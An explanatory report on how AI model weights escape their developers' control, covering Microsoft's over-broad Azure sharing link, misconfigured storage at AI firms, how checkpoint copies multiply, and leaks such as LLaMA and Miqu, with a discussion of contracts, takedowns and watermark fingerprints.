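HMAC-SHA256 is a standard function whose output nobody can practically reproduce without the key. When someone opens the link, Azure repeats the calculation with its own copy of the key and compares the result with the signature in the link. If someone has changed the expiry year from 2023 to 2053, the signatures don't match and Azure refuses the request.

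Azure therefore doesn't need a record of the link, and for an account SAS it doesn't keep one. According to *38TB of data accidentally exposed by Microsoft AI researchers*, a report by the cloud security company Wiz, the creator's browser downloads the key and signs the link, so Azure doesn't log the link's creation. Administrators cannot look up a list of links, and the storage account still appears private. They can turn on logging for each account, at a cost that rises with traffic, but the logs show only links that someone has used.

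Cancelling one of these links early is also difficult. The owner has to replace the account key, which disables every other link that relies on it. Microsoft's *Use stored access policies to delegate access to Azure Storage* warns that the owner must then update every application that used the old key. Stopping one leaked link may therefore interrupt several teams' work.

Closing the creator's work account doesn't cancel the link either, because the signature depends on the storage account's key and not on her login. If an engineer resigns, her link to a checkpoint keeps working until it expires or someone changes the key.

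### Microsoft's 38 terabytes

Wiz searches the internet for storage that its owners have exposed by accident. In June 2023 it found an account SAS in a public repository on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Microsoft's AI researchers had created the repository to give away image-recognition models, and told readers to download them from the link. (Wiz's summary calls the shared files training data, but its detailed account describes models.)

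The link gave access to the entire storage account, including 38 terabytes of private data. Backups of two employees' computers in the account contained passwords to Microsoft services, private keys and more than 30,000 internal Teams messages from 359 employees.

The link also gave full control, so any visitor could have deleted or overwritten files. The models were in a format that can run hidden code when someone loads them, so an intruder could have altered them to infect the computers of people who trusted Microsoft's repository, though Wiz doesn't report that anyone did.

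| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| July 20, 2020 | The link appears on GitHub, valid until October 5, 2021 |
| October 6, 2021 | The link's expiry date changes to October 6, 2051 |
| June 22, 2023 | Wiz reports the exposure to Microsoft |
| June 24, 2023 | Microsoft disables the link |
| July 7, 2023 | A replacement link appears on GitHub |
| August 16, 2023 | Microsoft finishes investigating the possible impact |
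| September 18, 2023 | The companies publish their accounts |

The October 2021 entry is the best evidence of motive. The first link had expired the day before, so readers could no longer download the models. Because the signature covers the expiry date, nobody could extend the old link by editing it. Someone had to generate a new one, and could have chosen narrower access and an earlier expiry date. Neither company explains the choice of 2051, but the thirty-year lifetime was probably a matter of convenience, since a researcher who had just dealt with a broken link would want to avoid another.

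The breadth of access looks more like an error. Microsoft (2023) wrote that the researcher had included the link "inadvertently", and nobody giving away models gains anything by publishing colleagues' backups. Someone seems to have changed the default expiry date. Microsoft's instructions for one Azure service give a default of 48 hours, though that default may not have applied in 2021. Azure set no maximum for links signed with the account key, so it accepted a date thirty years away.

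Microsoft's account is more reassuring than Wiz's. Microsoft attributes the backups to two former employees and reports no exposed customer data and no risk to other internal services. It doesn't explain why the passwords Wiz found posed no such risk, though they may already have stopped working. Neither company says whether anyone else used the link in almost three years.

They also don't explain why an account for sharing models contained backups of people's computers. The two employees may have used it for convenience, since research storage is large and close at hand. If so, they made a convenience copy inside the company, and a link that was too broad exposed it.

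Microsoft's scanner had already detected the link during a check of its public repositories, but the finding was marked as a false alarm. Microsoft has since fixed the cause but has not described it.

### Similar exposures at AI companies

Default settings played a larger part at Anthropic. In March 2026, Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic left details of an unreleased model, invite-only CEO retreat* that close to 3,000 unpublished files from the company's website system were readable without a login. The system made each upload public unless someone marked it private, and anyone could use technical requests to get information about the files it held. Many were old banners and logos, but others described an unreleased model and a private event for chief executives. Anthropic secured the files after Fortune, Nolan's magazine, contacted it.

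Anthropic blamed "human error in the CMS configuration", meaning the settings of its content management system. It said the files were early drafts and didn't involve its AI systems, core infrastructure or customer data. People forgot to restrict files, but the public default explains more than any one person's lapse, because with thousands of uploads somebody was bound to forget. If uploads had been private by default, forgetting to change the setting would only have left a picture missing from a web page.

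Five days later, Anthropic published a version of Claude Code, its programming tool, with an internal file that exposed roughly 512,000 lines of source code. Ng's *How Basic Oversights Exposed Anthropic's Secrets* calls both incidents packaging failures. That term fits the code better than the website files, because the code went out inside a software package. Neither incident suggests that an employee wanted to take work home.

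In 2025, Business Insider found that Scale AI, a training-data supplier, ran projects for Google, Meta and xAI through Google Docs that anyone with the link could open. Some were marked confidential, and strangers could edit some of them, according to TechRepublic's *Scale AI Leaks Meta, Google, xAI Confidential Files*. A Google Doc is normally private at first, so somebody had to widen the access. The most likely reason is convenience, since an open link saves a manager from adding and removing each contractor by name.

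Contractors called the system "incredibly janky". If managers chose it, the staff who used it were following company practice. Using it could weaken Scale's trade-secret claims in court.

Programmers also sometimes publish code that contains access tokens, which are strings of characters that a program presents in place of a password. Wiz's *Exposure Report* found working tokens or other credentials from 65% of the companies on the Forbes AI 50, a list of prominent private AI companies, excluding the few that weren't on GitHub.

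The worst example for model security was a token for Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. It gave access to about 1,000 private models at a company Wiz didn't name. The token was in a deleted fork (a copy of a repository), whose history can remain available after deletion. Wiz also found employees' keys to Weights & Biases, a service for tracking training runs. These keys exposed the training data of many of the company's private models.

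Wiz doesn't say how valuable the models were or whether anyone had downloaded them. The 65% figure includes every company with at least one leak, so it covers much less serious cases too. Wiz sells tools that find such leaks, but it also looked in places that ordinary scans miss, including employees' personal repositories, and it found a leak at one company that had no public repositories.

These leaks probably combine convenience with error. A programmer pastes a token into a script because that is the quickest way to get it running, then forgets to remove it before publishing the code. SecureWorld's *Two-Thirds of Leading AI Companies Leaking Secrets on GitHub, Report Finds* (2025) reported that Wiz researchers Shay Berkovich and Rami McCarthy said rapid development and open collaboration can outpace security controls. Deleting the file afterwards isn't enough because the old version may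 survive in the version history, so the owner has to cancel the token.

### Shorter lives for links

Microsoft recommends that Azure sharing links last an hour or less. That suits an app that fetches a picture for a user, but it's useless for a public repository that people will visit for years. It's also awkward for large files, because a program that spends three hours downloading a checkpoint in pieces would need new links partway through. Researchers who run into this repeatedly will ask for a longer limit or find another way to transfer the files.

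An administrator can set a maximum link lifetime for each storage account. By default, Azure still accepts links that exceed it and only records their use, if logging is on. To refuse them, the administrator must choose the "Block" setting. According to Microsoft's *Configure an expiration policy for shared access signatures*, some owners must replace their account keys before they can set a limit, and any limit under three days interrupts Azure File Sync, which keeps office file servers matched with cloud storage. An account that uses File Sync therefore can't follow the one-hour rule.

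A stored access policy makes links easier to cancel. The owner saves the expiry date and permissions in Azure, and the links refer to that policy. Microsoft has demonstrated that deleting the policy stops the links from working, without the owner having to change the key. But each container can have only five policies, and they don't work with an account SAS, the type of link the researchers published in 2020.

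### Links that require a login

A user delegation shared access signature (SAS) lasts at most seven days, can't grant more than its creator's own rights, and can be traced to its creator. The recipient still doesn't have to log in, so a stranger who gets a leaked link could use it for up to a week.

In February 2026, Microsoft announced a public preview of a stricter version of the sharing link (ellievail, 2026, *Restrict usage of user delegation SAS to an Entra ID identity*). It works only for a named person who signs in through Entra, Microsoft's login system. Microsoft charges nothing extra, but the recipient has to look up two identification codes and send them to the link's creator. If the recipient belongs to another organization, the owner must also change a setting on the storage account.

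That is a reasonable amount of work to share an unreleased model with one outside tester, but someone sending a file at six in the evening may still prefer a link that works immediately. A login also can't help with files meant for the public, since the publisher doesn't know in advance who will want them.

### Scanning and separate storage

Scanners that look for tokens and sharing links in published code find mistakes only after publication, and someone still has to act on the results. Microsoft's scanner had flagged the exposed link, but the alert was wrongly marked as a false alarm. After the exposure, Microsoft expanded the detection it supplies to GitHub, which had covered links to sensitive content, to include links that last too long or grant too much access. A broader scanner catches more mistakes but also gives staff more harmless alerts to check.

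Outside researchers can help only if companies receive their warnings and act on them. Almost half of Wiz's warnings to AI companies failed to arrive or got no answer, and many companies had no official channel for reporting such problems. Scanning public code also doesn't find links in chat messages or personal mailboxes.

Wiz recommends a separate storage account for anything a company shares with outsiders. Had Microsoft's researchers used one, the same misconfigured link would have opened only files meant for the public, although visitors could still have tampered with them. The company has to maintain another account and perhaps pay to store second copies of large files. Researchers also need to get such an account quickly, or they'll share from the one they already have. A separate account is probably the best of these measures for published models, because it limits the damage even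 when someone chooses the wrong settings.

Nobody should be able to open an unreleased checkpoint with a link alone. Wiz describes how a company can stop staff from creating links with the account key. The company blocks the operation that retrieves the key, then replaces the existing keys so that old links fail. Staff can still create links through their own logins. Any application that relies on the old keys will stop working until someone updates it, so the company has to find those applications before replacing the keys.

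## How copies of model checkpoints multiply

Restricting sharing links protects the checkpoints in one storage account, but a model in development is stored in many other places. Training software saves it every few hours, researchers convert and compress it, and partners receive copies to run. Most of these copies are legitimate and stay on approved systems. But somebody could take any of them home, and the later copies tend to be smaller and easier to use than the first.

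### How large a copy is

The size of a weight file depends on two numbers:

file size = number of parameters × bytes per parameter

The weights file of a model with 70 billion parameters (individual weights) is 140 GB at 16 bits per weight or 35 GB at 4 bits. A checkpoint for resuming training is much larger because it usually also contains two running averages per weight, which the optimizer (the algorithm that adjusts the weights) uses to choose its next adjustment. If all three numbers are stored in 32 bits, or four bytes, each parameter takes up 12 bytes and the checkpoint takes up 840 GB. Someone who only wants to run the model can delete the averages.

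*Reversible Foundations* (2026), which describes growing a model in stages from 2 billion to 120 billion parameters, compares the file sizes of three of the developers' models with their published parameter counts. At 16 bits per parameter, the file sizes match the formula to within 0.004%.

The formula can also be used to calculate the bits per parameter from a model's file size. The Chinese company Moonshot AI published the weights of its Kimi K3 model in July 2026. According to TechNews' *月之暗面公開 Kimi K3 模型權重，成本效益高衝擊美國閉源陣營* (2026), the model has 2.8 trillion parameters and the download is 1.56 terabytes (TB). That is about 4.5 bits per parameter, so Moonshot must have compressed the weights before publishing them. At 16 bits per parameter, they would take up 5.6 TB.

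### Saves during training

Large training runs crash often, and a crash destroys all progress since the last save. Meta had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days while training its largest Llama 3 model, according to Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026). Lablup, which makes software for managing AI computing clusters, analyzed 55 days of training for Solar Open, a Korean model with 102 billion parameters. It counted 523 saves, most a little over two hours apart. Each save wrote about 1,295 GB, or 12.7 bytes per parameter, close to the 12 in the calculation above.

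Engineers have a standard formula for how often to save:

best interval = √(2 × time per save × average time between failures)

For most of the Solar Open run, a save took about 18 seconds, and failures came 56 hours apart on average. With those figures, the formula gives an interval of 45 minutes, a third of the one the team used. Saving that often would have cut the share of computing time lost to saves and crashes from 2.2% to about 1.3% and tripled the number of checkpoints. Faster storage shortens the best interval, which gives developers a reason to make more copies.

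The 523 saved checkpoints would total about 677 TB if they were all the same size. The cluster's storage grew by only about 510 TB, so the team presumably deleted at least a quarter of them. Even so, checkpoints were the main reason that stored data more than doubled.

Besides recovering from crashes, teams save checkpoints to pause a run for a more urgent job, return to a point before training went wrong, or study how a model changes (*Understanding LLM Checkpoint/Restore I/O Strategies and Patterns*, 2025). Some teams save after every training step, although *BitSnap* (2025) gives every few hundred steps as typical. People who study how models learn want many old checkpoints at once. *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* (2026) used 42 checkpoints of a single open model, OLMo 3, from three stages of its training.

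Raw training checkpoints are awkward to take home because each machine in the cluster writes its own part. In the Solar Open run, 48 machines each wrote about 26 GB per checkpoint and 12 others each wrote about 2 GB. A single checkpoint can consist of thousands of files, which someone has to combine before the model will run on an ordinary computer.

One of the last few routine saves from a training run can be as valuable as the final model. The 120-billion-parameter model in *Reversible Foundations* trained for 5,184 steps, but its developers published the periodic save from step 5,161.

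### From one model to many files

Suppose a company trains a 70-billion-parameter model, saves it 523 times and keeps every tenth save. It then has 52 checkpoints of 840 GB each, or about 44 TB in all.

To test a checkpoint, researchers usually convert it to a format that other programs can open. *Agaram 2.5B* (2026) describes doing this for a small Tamil language model while training was still running. One converted copy gave nearly the same outputs as the original. If the company in the example converts all 52 checkpoints, it has 52 more copies, each 140 GB and without the optimizer's averages. Each copy is a single file or a few large ones, so this routine step turns an awkward set of fragments into something a person can carry.

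*Towards Efficient LLM Storage Reduction via Tensor Deduplication and Delta Compression* (Wang, Lan and colleagues, 2025) found that two file formats, safetensors and GGUF, accounted for more than 90% of the storage used by public language models on Hugging Face. Developers mostly use safetensors for full-precision weights and GGUF for quantized ones. Programs that run models on home computers can open GGUF files directly.

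The next step is fine-tuning, which means training a finished model on a smaller set of data, for example to make it better at law or customer service. Each fine-tuned version is normally a complete new set of weights. Wang and colleagues counted 447,457 fine-tuned models on Hugging Face, 99.64% of the total, or about 280 for each original model. Anyone can upload to Hugging Face, so a company's internal ratio is surely lower. If the company in the example makes ten fine-tuned versions, its total rises to 114 copies.

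Then someone quantizes the fine-tuned versions, often several times each, because different machines have different amounts of memory. The French developer Mistral released the weights of its trillion-parameter model, Mistral Large 4, on October 29, 2026. Unsloth, which makes tools for running and training models on smaller machines, offers ten versions of it, which range from 233 GB to 1,115 GB and total 5.5 TB. Two quantized versions of each fine-tuned model would bring the example to 134 copies.

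Instead of changing a model's weights, a researcher can train an adapter, a much smaller set of numbers that adjusts them, most often with a method called low-rank adaptation (LoRA). A model's weights are arranged in large tables, and one with 8,192 rows and 8,192 columns has 67 million numbers. A rank-16 LoRA adapter represents the changes to that table with two narrow tables of 8,192 by 16, or 262,144 numbers in total. If a researcher adapts four such tables in each layer of a 70-billion-parameter model with 80 layers, the adapter has 84 million numbers. At 16 bits each, that is about 168 MB, which uploads in just over a minute on a slow home connection.

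An adapter needs the original model to work, so researchers often add its adjustments to the original weights and save the result as a merged model. This turns a 168 MB adapter into another 140 GB model. Researchers also make merged models by averaging the weights of several fine-tuned versions. This takes little computing, so one person can make a dozen in an afternoon.

### Copies at partners and in backups

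Companies that sell access to a model through a cloud provider generally need copies on that provider's servers, often in several regions. Six such copies would bring the total in the example to 140. Other partners need the weights for a single task. Unsloth's *Mistral Large 4* thanks Mistral for "day zero access", which suggests that Unsloth received the weights in time to prepare its versions for release day. Wang and colleagues note that Hugging Face also hosts a large number of private models. Wiz found that an access token leaked from one company gave access to about 1,000 of them.

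Backups create extra copies of a checkpoint without anyone deciding to copy it. *Building a Shared Resource HPC Center Across University Schools and Institutes* (2020) describes a university computing center whose staff back up users' long-term storage to a separate system at another location. If a researcher there moves a checkpoint into that storage, the backup system ends up with a second copy. Deleting the first copy doesn't necessarily delete the second, at least not right away.

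The total of 140 is an illustration, since the numbers after the training saves are invented. Real companies may keep fewer checkpoints or make many more experimental versions. But a security team that protects only the final model file in the official folder would leave almost all of these files unprotected.

### How long a copy takes to move

Network speeds are in bits, and a byte has eight bits, so the calculation is:

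transfer time = size in gigabytes × 8 ÷ speed in gigabits per second

A fast office connection might carry 1 gigabit per second, while a home connection might upload at about 20 megabits per second. The times below assume uninterrupted transfers.

| Copy | Size | At 1 gigabit per second | At 20 megabits per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion parameters, 4 bits | 35 GB | 5 minutes | 3.9 hours |
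| 70 billion parameters, 16 bits | 140 GB | 19 minutes | 15.6 hours |
| 70 billion parameters, with optimizer state | 840 GB | 1.9 hours | 3.9 days |
| Mistral Large 4, smallest version | 233 GB | 31 minutes | 26 hours |
| Mistral Large 4, 4-bit version | 605 GB | 1.3 hours | 2.8 days |
| Mistral Large 4, 8-bit version | 1,115 GB | 2.5 hours | 5.2 days |
| One trillion parameters, 16 bits | 2,000 GB | 4.4 hours | 9.3 days |
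| One trillion parameters, with optimizer state | 12,000 GB | 27 hours | 56 days |

The formula predicts 500 GB for a trillion parameters at 4 bits, but Unsloth's 4-bit file is 605 GB. Unsloth keeps some weights at higher precision, so the average is about 4.8 bits per weight. Its smallest version is labeled "1-bit" but averages about 1.9 bits per weight.

For its 2024 study on protecting model weights, the US research organization RAND interviewed 32 experts, including 14 senior staff at leading AI companies. RAND argues that unauthorized copying of frontier models is easier to monitor or prevent because the models can be terabytes in size. This is convincing for a full training checkpoint of a trillion-parameter model, since a 12 TB upload from home would take longer than a night and is very unlikely to happen by accident. It is less convincing for the smallest version of the same model,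 which someone could upload from an office in half an hour. Size also gives little protection against portable drives, since a pocket-sized 2 TB drive has room for any one of Unsloth's ten versions.

### What fits on a laptop

Running a model at a reasonable speed takes somewhat more memory than the size of its file. The 140 GB version of a 70-billion-parameter model fits on most laptop disks, but few laptops have the memory to run it. The 35 GB version runs on a laptop with 64 GB of memory. The 840 GB checkpoint would fill most of a one-terabyte disk, and the researcher would gain little from it at home, because training a model of this size takes a cluster.

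Mistral Large 4 is harder to run. Its smallest version fits on a laptop's disk, but Unsloth recommends at least 256 GB of memory, which it says one Mac Studio desktop or two Nvidia DGX Spark desktops can provide. The 4-bit version needs 630 GB. A researcher could therefore carry a trillion-parameter model home on a laptop, but would need expensive equipment there to use it.

The smallest files lose some quality. Unsloth measured how often each version's most likely next token (a word or part of a word) matched the original model's, and found 97.8% agreement for the 4-bit version and 90.6% for the smallest. A different token may matter little if it is a synonym, but in a long programming task one wrong choice can spoil what follows. Unsloth also promotes these files, and this measure doesn't show how well a model completes whole tasks. Even the smallest version would probably be good enough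 for a researcher who wants to try a few prompts over the weekend.

### Which copies keep most of the value

Much of a model's value comes from the cost of training it. RAND cites estimates of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both now old models. Someone who obtains the weights avoids that cost, so a file derived from them is also worth stealing if it saves most of the training work.

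A 4-bit copy of a model takes up a quarter of the space of the original and is still usable. Sella Nevo, who led RAND's study, said in an interview that such models "work reasonably well" (Rodriguez and Harris, *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models*, 2024), and Unsloth's more recent measurements support him. A competitor who obtained the compressed file would get nearly all of the model's capability, even though the employee who made it might think of it as a rough copy for testing.

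Fine-tuned and merged versions keep the original model's value too. Wang and colleagues compared several fine-tuned models with the one they came from and found that most of the weights had changed very little or not at all. So a version tuned for a minor internal task, with a dull file name, still contains almost everything that the company's main model learned. A thief may prefer a version tuned for an experiment if the researcher removed its safety training.

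A stolen adapter is of little use without the original model. But if the company built its product on public weights, such as Mistral's, the adapter may contain everything the company added, and it is small enough to send through some email systems.

RAND notes that there is no point in securing particular copies of a model once its weights are public. Mistral previewed Large 4 earlier in October 2026, then trained it for another three weeks before the release, according to Stanciuc's *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model* (2026). A copy of the finished weights on an employee's home computer would have been a serious matter on October 28, before the release, but harmless on October 30. A copy of an internal fine-tuned version would still have been sensitive after the release.

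### Why scratch storage pushes people to copy

Computing clusters keep most working files on scratch storage, which is large, fast and shared. The Swiss supercomputer Alps, where researchers trained the Apertus language model, has 105 petabytes of it (a petabyte is 1,000 TB) but only 1 petabyte for users' home directories, according to *An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps* (2026). The operators have since added 10 petabytes to help manage the scratch data.

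Scratch storage fills up quickly. The Solar Open cluster was using 43% of its capacity at the end of Lablup's study, and at the same rate of growth it would have been full in under five months. Many computing centers therefore have rules for deleting files. The Texas Advanced Computing Center (TACC) deleted any scratch file that nobody had opened for more than ten days, according to *A distributed file system for a wide-area high performance computing infrastructure* (2010). A researcher who went away for two weeks could come back to find their files deleted. Scratch storage is often not backed up, as at the university center above.

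Official archives can be slow. *Considering Time in Designing Large-Scale Systems for Scientific Computing* (2015) quotes scientists talking after an engineer warned them that staff would soon clear the temporary directory. One guessed that reading 15 TB back from tape would take a week. In the example above, 15 TB is the size of 18 training checkpoints.

A researcher who expects to lose a checkpoint will look for another place to put it. An 840 GB checkpoint may not fit in the home directory. Discarding the optimizer's averages and halving the precision reduces the file to 140 GB, and quantizing it to 4 bits makes it small enough for a USB stick or a personal cloud account. Strict storage limits therefore encourage people to make the small, usable copy that is easiest to take out of the company, even if they only want to avoid losing four months' work.

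The Tamil model's developers faced a similar problem with a rented machine. Their $5,000 budget limited how long they could rent it, and everything on it would disappear when the rental ended. They set up a DGX Spark to copy the newest checkpoint about every two hours, or some 70 times in a run of 148 hours. Another program archived a copy to a local disk every 10,000 steps. The rented machine shut itself down only after the copying program had confirmed that the final checkpoint was safe. The team still had to copy by hand some files that the program had left out. The team planned this copying and used its own equipment, so it was not convenience copying. But an employee with no such system has the same reason to copy the files, and may have only a personal drive to copy them to.

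The evidence for this pressure is indirect. The deletion rules come from universities and public computing centers, and some are more than a decade old. Large AI companies don't publish theirs, and some may have enough storage to keep everything that matters. *A Survey of LLM × DATA* (2025) describes how ByteDance's checkpoint system moves files to slower, cheaper disks after evaluation, which frees fast storage without deleting anything. Nobody has published a count of how many researchers move checkpoints to personal storage to avoid deletion.

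### Weights on laptops at AI companies

Public first-hand accounts of employees keeping confidential weights on laptops or in personal accounts are very hard to find. The closest is Nevo's advice in the 2024 interview that companies should keep all copies in a central system with access controls and "should not have copies of the weights lying around in people's laptops". He declined to discuss any of the leading companies by name when asked whether they already had such systems, but said his general sense was that they had not fully put them in place. Even at the companies he thought took security most seriously, hundreds of people had access to the weights.

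Nevo's team had interviewed security staff at these companies, so he was probably warning against a practice that some of them had seen. However, he did not say that he knew of weights on a particular person's laptop, and companies have had more than two years to improve since his remarks.

He also gave a calculation about theft that applies to convenience copying. If a company gives 50 people full access and is 98% confident in each of them, the chance that all 50 are trustworthy is about 36% (0.98^50). Taking a copy home is a smaller step than stealing one, so more people may be willing to do it. If 300 people have access and each has a 1% chance of taking a copy home in a given year, the chance that at least one does is 95%. Nobody has measured the 1%, and the calculation assumes that people decide independently. Colleagues tend to pick up each other's habits, so home copies could be concentrated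 in a few teams.

The lack of public accounts of staff taking weights home probably has several causes. Researchers who described doing so would be admitting to a breach of contract, and their employers have little to gain from publicity. Laws on reporting data breaches mostly concern personal data, which weights usually aren't. As with documents emailed home, nobody investigates a copy that causes no visible problem. RAND also acknowledges that AI companies can't responsibly share much of what they know about their own security. The known leaks, such as those of Meta's LLaMA and Mistral's Miqu, came to light because the weights appeared online for anyone to download.

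## Model weights leaked by authorised recipients

Meta's LLaMA and Mistral's Miqu both became public when outsiders to whom the companies had given legitimate access appear to have posted the weights online. This isn't quite convenience copying, because putting a model on a public forum doesn't make anyone's work easier, and an analyst using VERIS would more likely record the motive as fun or ideology. But neither leaker seems to have wanted money or meant harm, and the developers lost control of their files much as an employer does when an employee copies a report to a home computer.

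### Who gets a copy

Developers give weights to several kinds of outsiders, who need them for different reasons.

| Recipient | Why it wants the file | Would access through the developer's servers do? |
|---|---|---|
| Research licensee | To examine or change the weights | Only for studies of the model's answers |
| Early customer | To keep its own data on its own machines | Yes, if it agrees to send that data out |
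| Outside evaluator | To test the model, sometimes after further training | Usually, if the developer runs the extra training |
| Hosting partner | To sell access to the model | No |

The developer's data loss prevention (DLP) software doesn't run on authorised recipients' computers. The developer's security team can't see who opens the weights file or copies it to a laptop, and can't delete it. The developer also depends on people it has never met to protect the weights, because a customer that signs an agreement may give them to a dozen engineers.

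### LLaMA

Meta announced LLaMA, a family of four language models with 7 to 65 billion parameters, on February 24, 2023. Academics and people in government, civil society and industrial laboratories could apply for the weights under a noncommercial research license, and Meta decided case by case (Meta's *Introducing LLaMA*, 2023). Joelle Pineau, then Meta's head of AI research, said many people would have liked a fully open release, but that it wasn't "the responsible thing to do today" (VentureBeat's *Meta and Google news adds fuel to the open-source AI fire*). The vetting may not have been strict. The Decoder's *Meta's LLaMA leak* mentions numerous Reddit comments that Meta gave access without asking much, though anonymous comments are weak evidence.

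Within days, someone had posted the models on the forum 4chan as a torrent, a download in which users pass pieces of a file to one another. The AI researcher shawwn (2023) started the download and found that it would take more than 16 hours. Among the first files to arrive was the download link that Meta had sent to the leaker, who had apparently included it by accident. The link still worked and delivered the models from Meta's own servers at 220 megabytes per second. At that speed, all four models (118 billion parameters, or 236 GB at 16 bits per parameter) would take about 18 minutes to download.

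He told everyone about the link, and Meta shut it off within two hours. It was about two in the morning, and he was at a party. He went down to the basement, and 90 minutes later he had put a full copy on a Cloudflare storage service that doesn't charge for downloads. He then changed his download script to fetch the models from there.

Meta did not deny the leak. It told Vice that some people had tried to "circumvent the approval process", but that its release strategy still balanced responsibility and openness (*Facebook's Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online*). On March 20 a contractor acting for Meta sent GitHub a copyright complaint about shawwn's script. GitHub applied the complaint to the script's repository and all its copies, 403 repositories in total, according to GitHub's note on Meta's *Notice of Claimed Infringement via Email* (2023).

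In June, Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, the Democratic chair and Republican ranking member of the Senate Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, & the Law, wrote to Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive. They argued that Meta should have known the model would spread widely. They asked how many researchers Meta had approved, how it vetted them, what safeguards it used against a leak, and what it had done to track the copies. They also asked whether Meta had considered letting researchers use the model through an interface or on Meta's own machines instead of sending them files. Zuckerberg declined to comment on the letter but reaffirmed Meta's commitment to open science, according to VentureBeat's *Senate letter to Meta on LLaMA leak is a threat*.

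### Miqu

Around January 28, 2024, a user called "Miqu Dev" posted the model miqu-1-70b on Hugging Face, and someone linked to it on 4chan the same day. The post gave almost no information about the model except that it used Mistral's prompt format, the markers that show where a user's question begins and ends.

Users guessed that "Miqu" stood for "Mistral quantized". One tester quoted by the software company Second State found that the model scored on a standard chatbot test just behind Mistral Medium, which Mistral had not released for download. The Decoder's *Unintentional AI leak from Mistral becomes an unexpected powerhouse* reported that it did better in other users' tests than Mixtral, Mistral's strongest downloadable model at the time. None of this proved that Miqu was Mistral's, because anyone can copy a prompt format, and a model trained on Mistral Medium's answers might have scored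 similarly.

Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, confirmed on X a few days later that an "over-enthusiastic employee of one of our early access customers" had leaked a quantized and watermarked version of an old model. Mistral had trained it from Meta's Llama 2 to start working quickly with a few selected customers, and had shared it "quite openly". Mensch didn't ask Hugging Face to remove the model, but commented on the post that the uploader "might consider attribution" (VentureBeat's *Mistral CEO confirms leak of new open source AI model*).

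Mensch mentioned the watermark only in parentheses and didn't explain how it worked or whether Mistral had used it to find the customer. The watermark could have identified the source, but Mistral could also have found it by calling each of a few customers, or someone could have confessed.

### Later cases

No leak since Miqu seems to be as well documented. The closest is the leak of the largest version of Meta's Llama 3.1, which has 405 billion parameters. In July 2024, about a day before its expected release, a link to a download of roughly 764 GB was circulating, and a copy appeared on Hugging Face and then disappeared. Wallstreetcn's *Meta's Llama-3.1-405B leaked, available for download, outperforming GPT-4o!* (2024) traces the leak to a GitHub page of Microsoft's Azure, but it is unclear whether this refers to the weights or only the test results. A hosting partner would need an early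 copy, so one could have leaked the weights, but nobody has established this. The leak did little damage because Meta was about to publish the weights.

The most serious recent case involved unauthorised access to a model rather than a leaked file. In April 2026 Anthropic gave about 40 companies early access to Claude Mythos Preview, which is unusually good at finding security flaws. A handful of people in a private chat group gained access on the day of the announcement. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), drawing on Bloomberg's account, reported in *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* that one of them worked for an Anthropic contractor and that the group guessed the model's location from leaked information about the company's past practices. Anthropic said it had found no evidence of any effect on its core systems (The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic's restricted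 Mythos AI model*). There is no report that anyone obtained the weights.

David Lindner, a security executive, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that a leak was "bound to happen", since thousands of people at those companies probably had access.

### Why enthusiasts publish

Someone who steals a model for money wants to delay discovery and needs to keep the model scarce, because nobody pays for a file that is free on a forum. An enthusiast gains nothing from scarcity, enjoys having other people try the model, and can easily post it under a false name.

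For the developer, the main advantage of a public leak over a secret sale is that the leak is easier to notice. Mistral learned about Miqu within days, while a developer whose weights were secretly sold to a competitor might never find out. A public leak also gives no single rival a secret advantage. But it makes the model available to everyone, including competitors and foreign governments that would have paid for it and spammers who could never have afforded it.

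The evidence for this tendency comes from very few cases, and they are a biased sample, because outsiders don't hear about enthusiasts who share a model with a few friends. The Mythos group did keep quiet, although its members don't seem to have been after money either. They had good reason to, because Anthropic could cut off their access once it found out, as Meta had done with shawwn's link. Enthusiasts who have the model as a file keep it even after the leak is publicized, so they have less reason to be discreet.

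### Contracts and takedown requests

A contract can forbid the recipient from passing the weights on, limit access to named people and machines, and require the recipient to report any leak and delete its copies when the agreement ends. These terms are most useful before a leak. Afterwards, the developer can end the agreement and claim damages if it can show which recipient was responsible. It can't enforce the contract against strangers who downloaded the weights, because they never signed it.

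Contracts with companies also affect the companies' staff only indirectly. The employee who leaked Miqu may never have read Mistral's terms. A developer can reduce this problem by requiring each person who gets access to sign the terms, which also gives the developer a list of those people.

Meta relied on copyright against people with whom it had no agreement. The law is unsettled on whether copyright covers weights, because a training algorithm chooses the numbers. Trade-secret law is no more useful once thousands of people have the file, because the weights are no longer secret.

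Takedown requests work on companies that host files, not on people who already have them. The 403 repositories GitHub dealt with contained a script for downloading LLaMA, not the weights, which were elsewhere. Nobody can take down a torrent this way, because each downloader can supply the file to others. 404 Media's *$260 Million AI Company Releases Chatbot That Gives Detailed Instructions on Murder* explains that a torrent link can be a line of text that people can paste anywhere, and that the download works as long as one person still offers the file.

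Mistral would have had the same trouble. When a Hugging Face user asked for Miqu's removal, in a thread titled *Ethical issue(s)*, one person promised to upload it again and another said they were already sharing it by torrent. Others had started building on it. The maker of *miqu-1-103b-GGUF* combined three overlapping 40-layer blocks from the leaked 80-layer model into a 120-layer model, and recommended Mistral's official models in the credits.

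A prompt takedown still makes the file harder for casual users to find and warns businesses that they would be using the model without a license. These effects may matter more to a developer worried about losing customers than to one worried about criminals.

### Watermarks and fingerprints

A watermark is a hidden mark that shows where a model came from. The developer can put it in the weights or train the model to give an odd, prearranged answer to a secret question. The secret question is useful when someone sells access to a stolen model without sharing its weights. A fingerprint is a watermark that differs for each recipient.

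A developer can trace a leaked model to its recipient by marking each recipient's copy with a different 32-bit code. The developer secretly assigns 1,000 weights to each bit, then raises those weights very slightly if the bit is 1 and lowers them if it is 0. This changes 32,000 weights, or about one in two million in a 70-billion-parameter model, which is too few to affect its quality. To read the code from a leaked copy, the developer compares it with the original and takes a majority vote for each bit. Suppose quantization and further training have altered the weights so much that only 60% of the marks still point the right way. About 600 of each bit's 1,000 weights would still be correct, with a typical variation of about 15, so the majority would almost never be wrong.

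Two recipients can defeat this scheme by comparing their copies to find where the weights differ and erasing the marks there. Someone with only one copy could add random noise to all the weights, but removing the marks this way would take enough noise to damage the model. Few enthusiasts are likely to do either.

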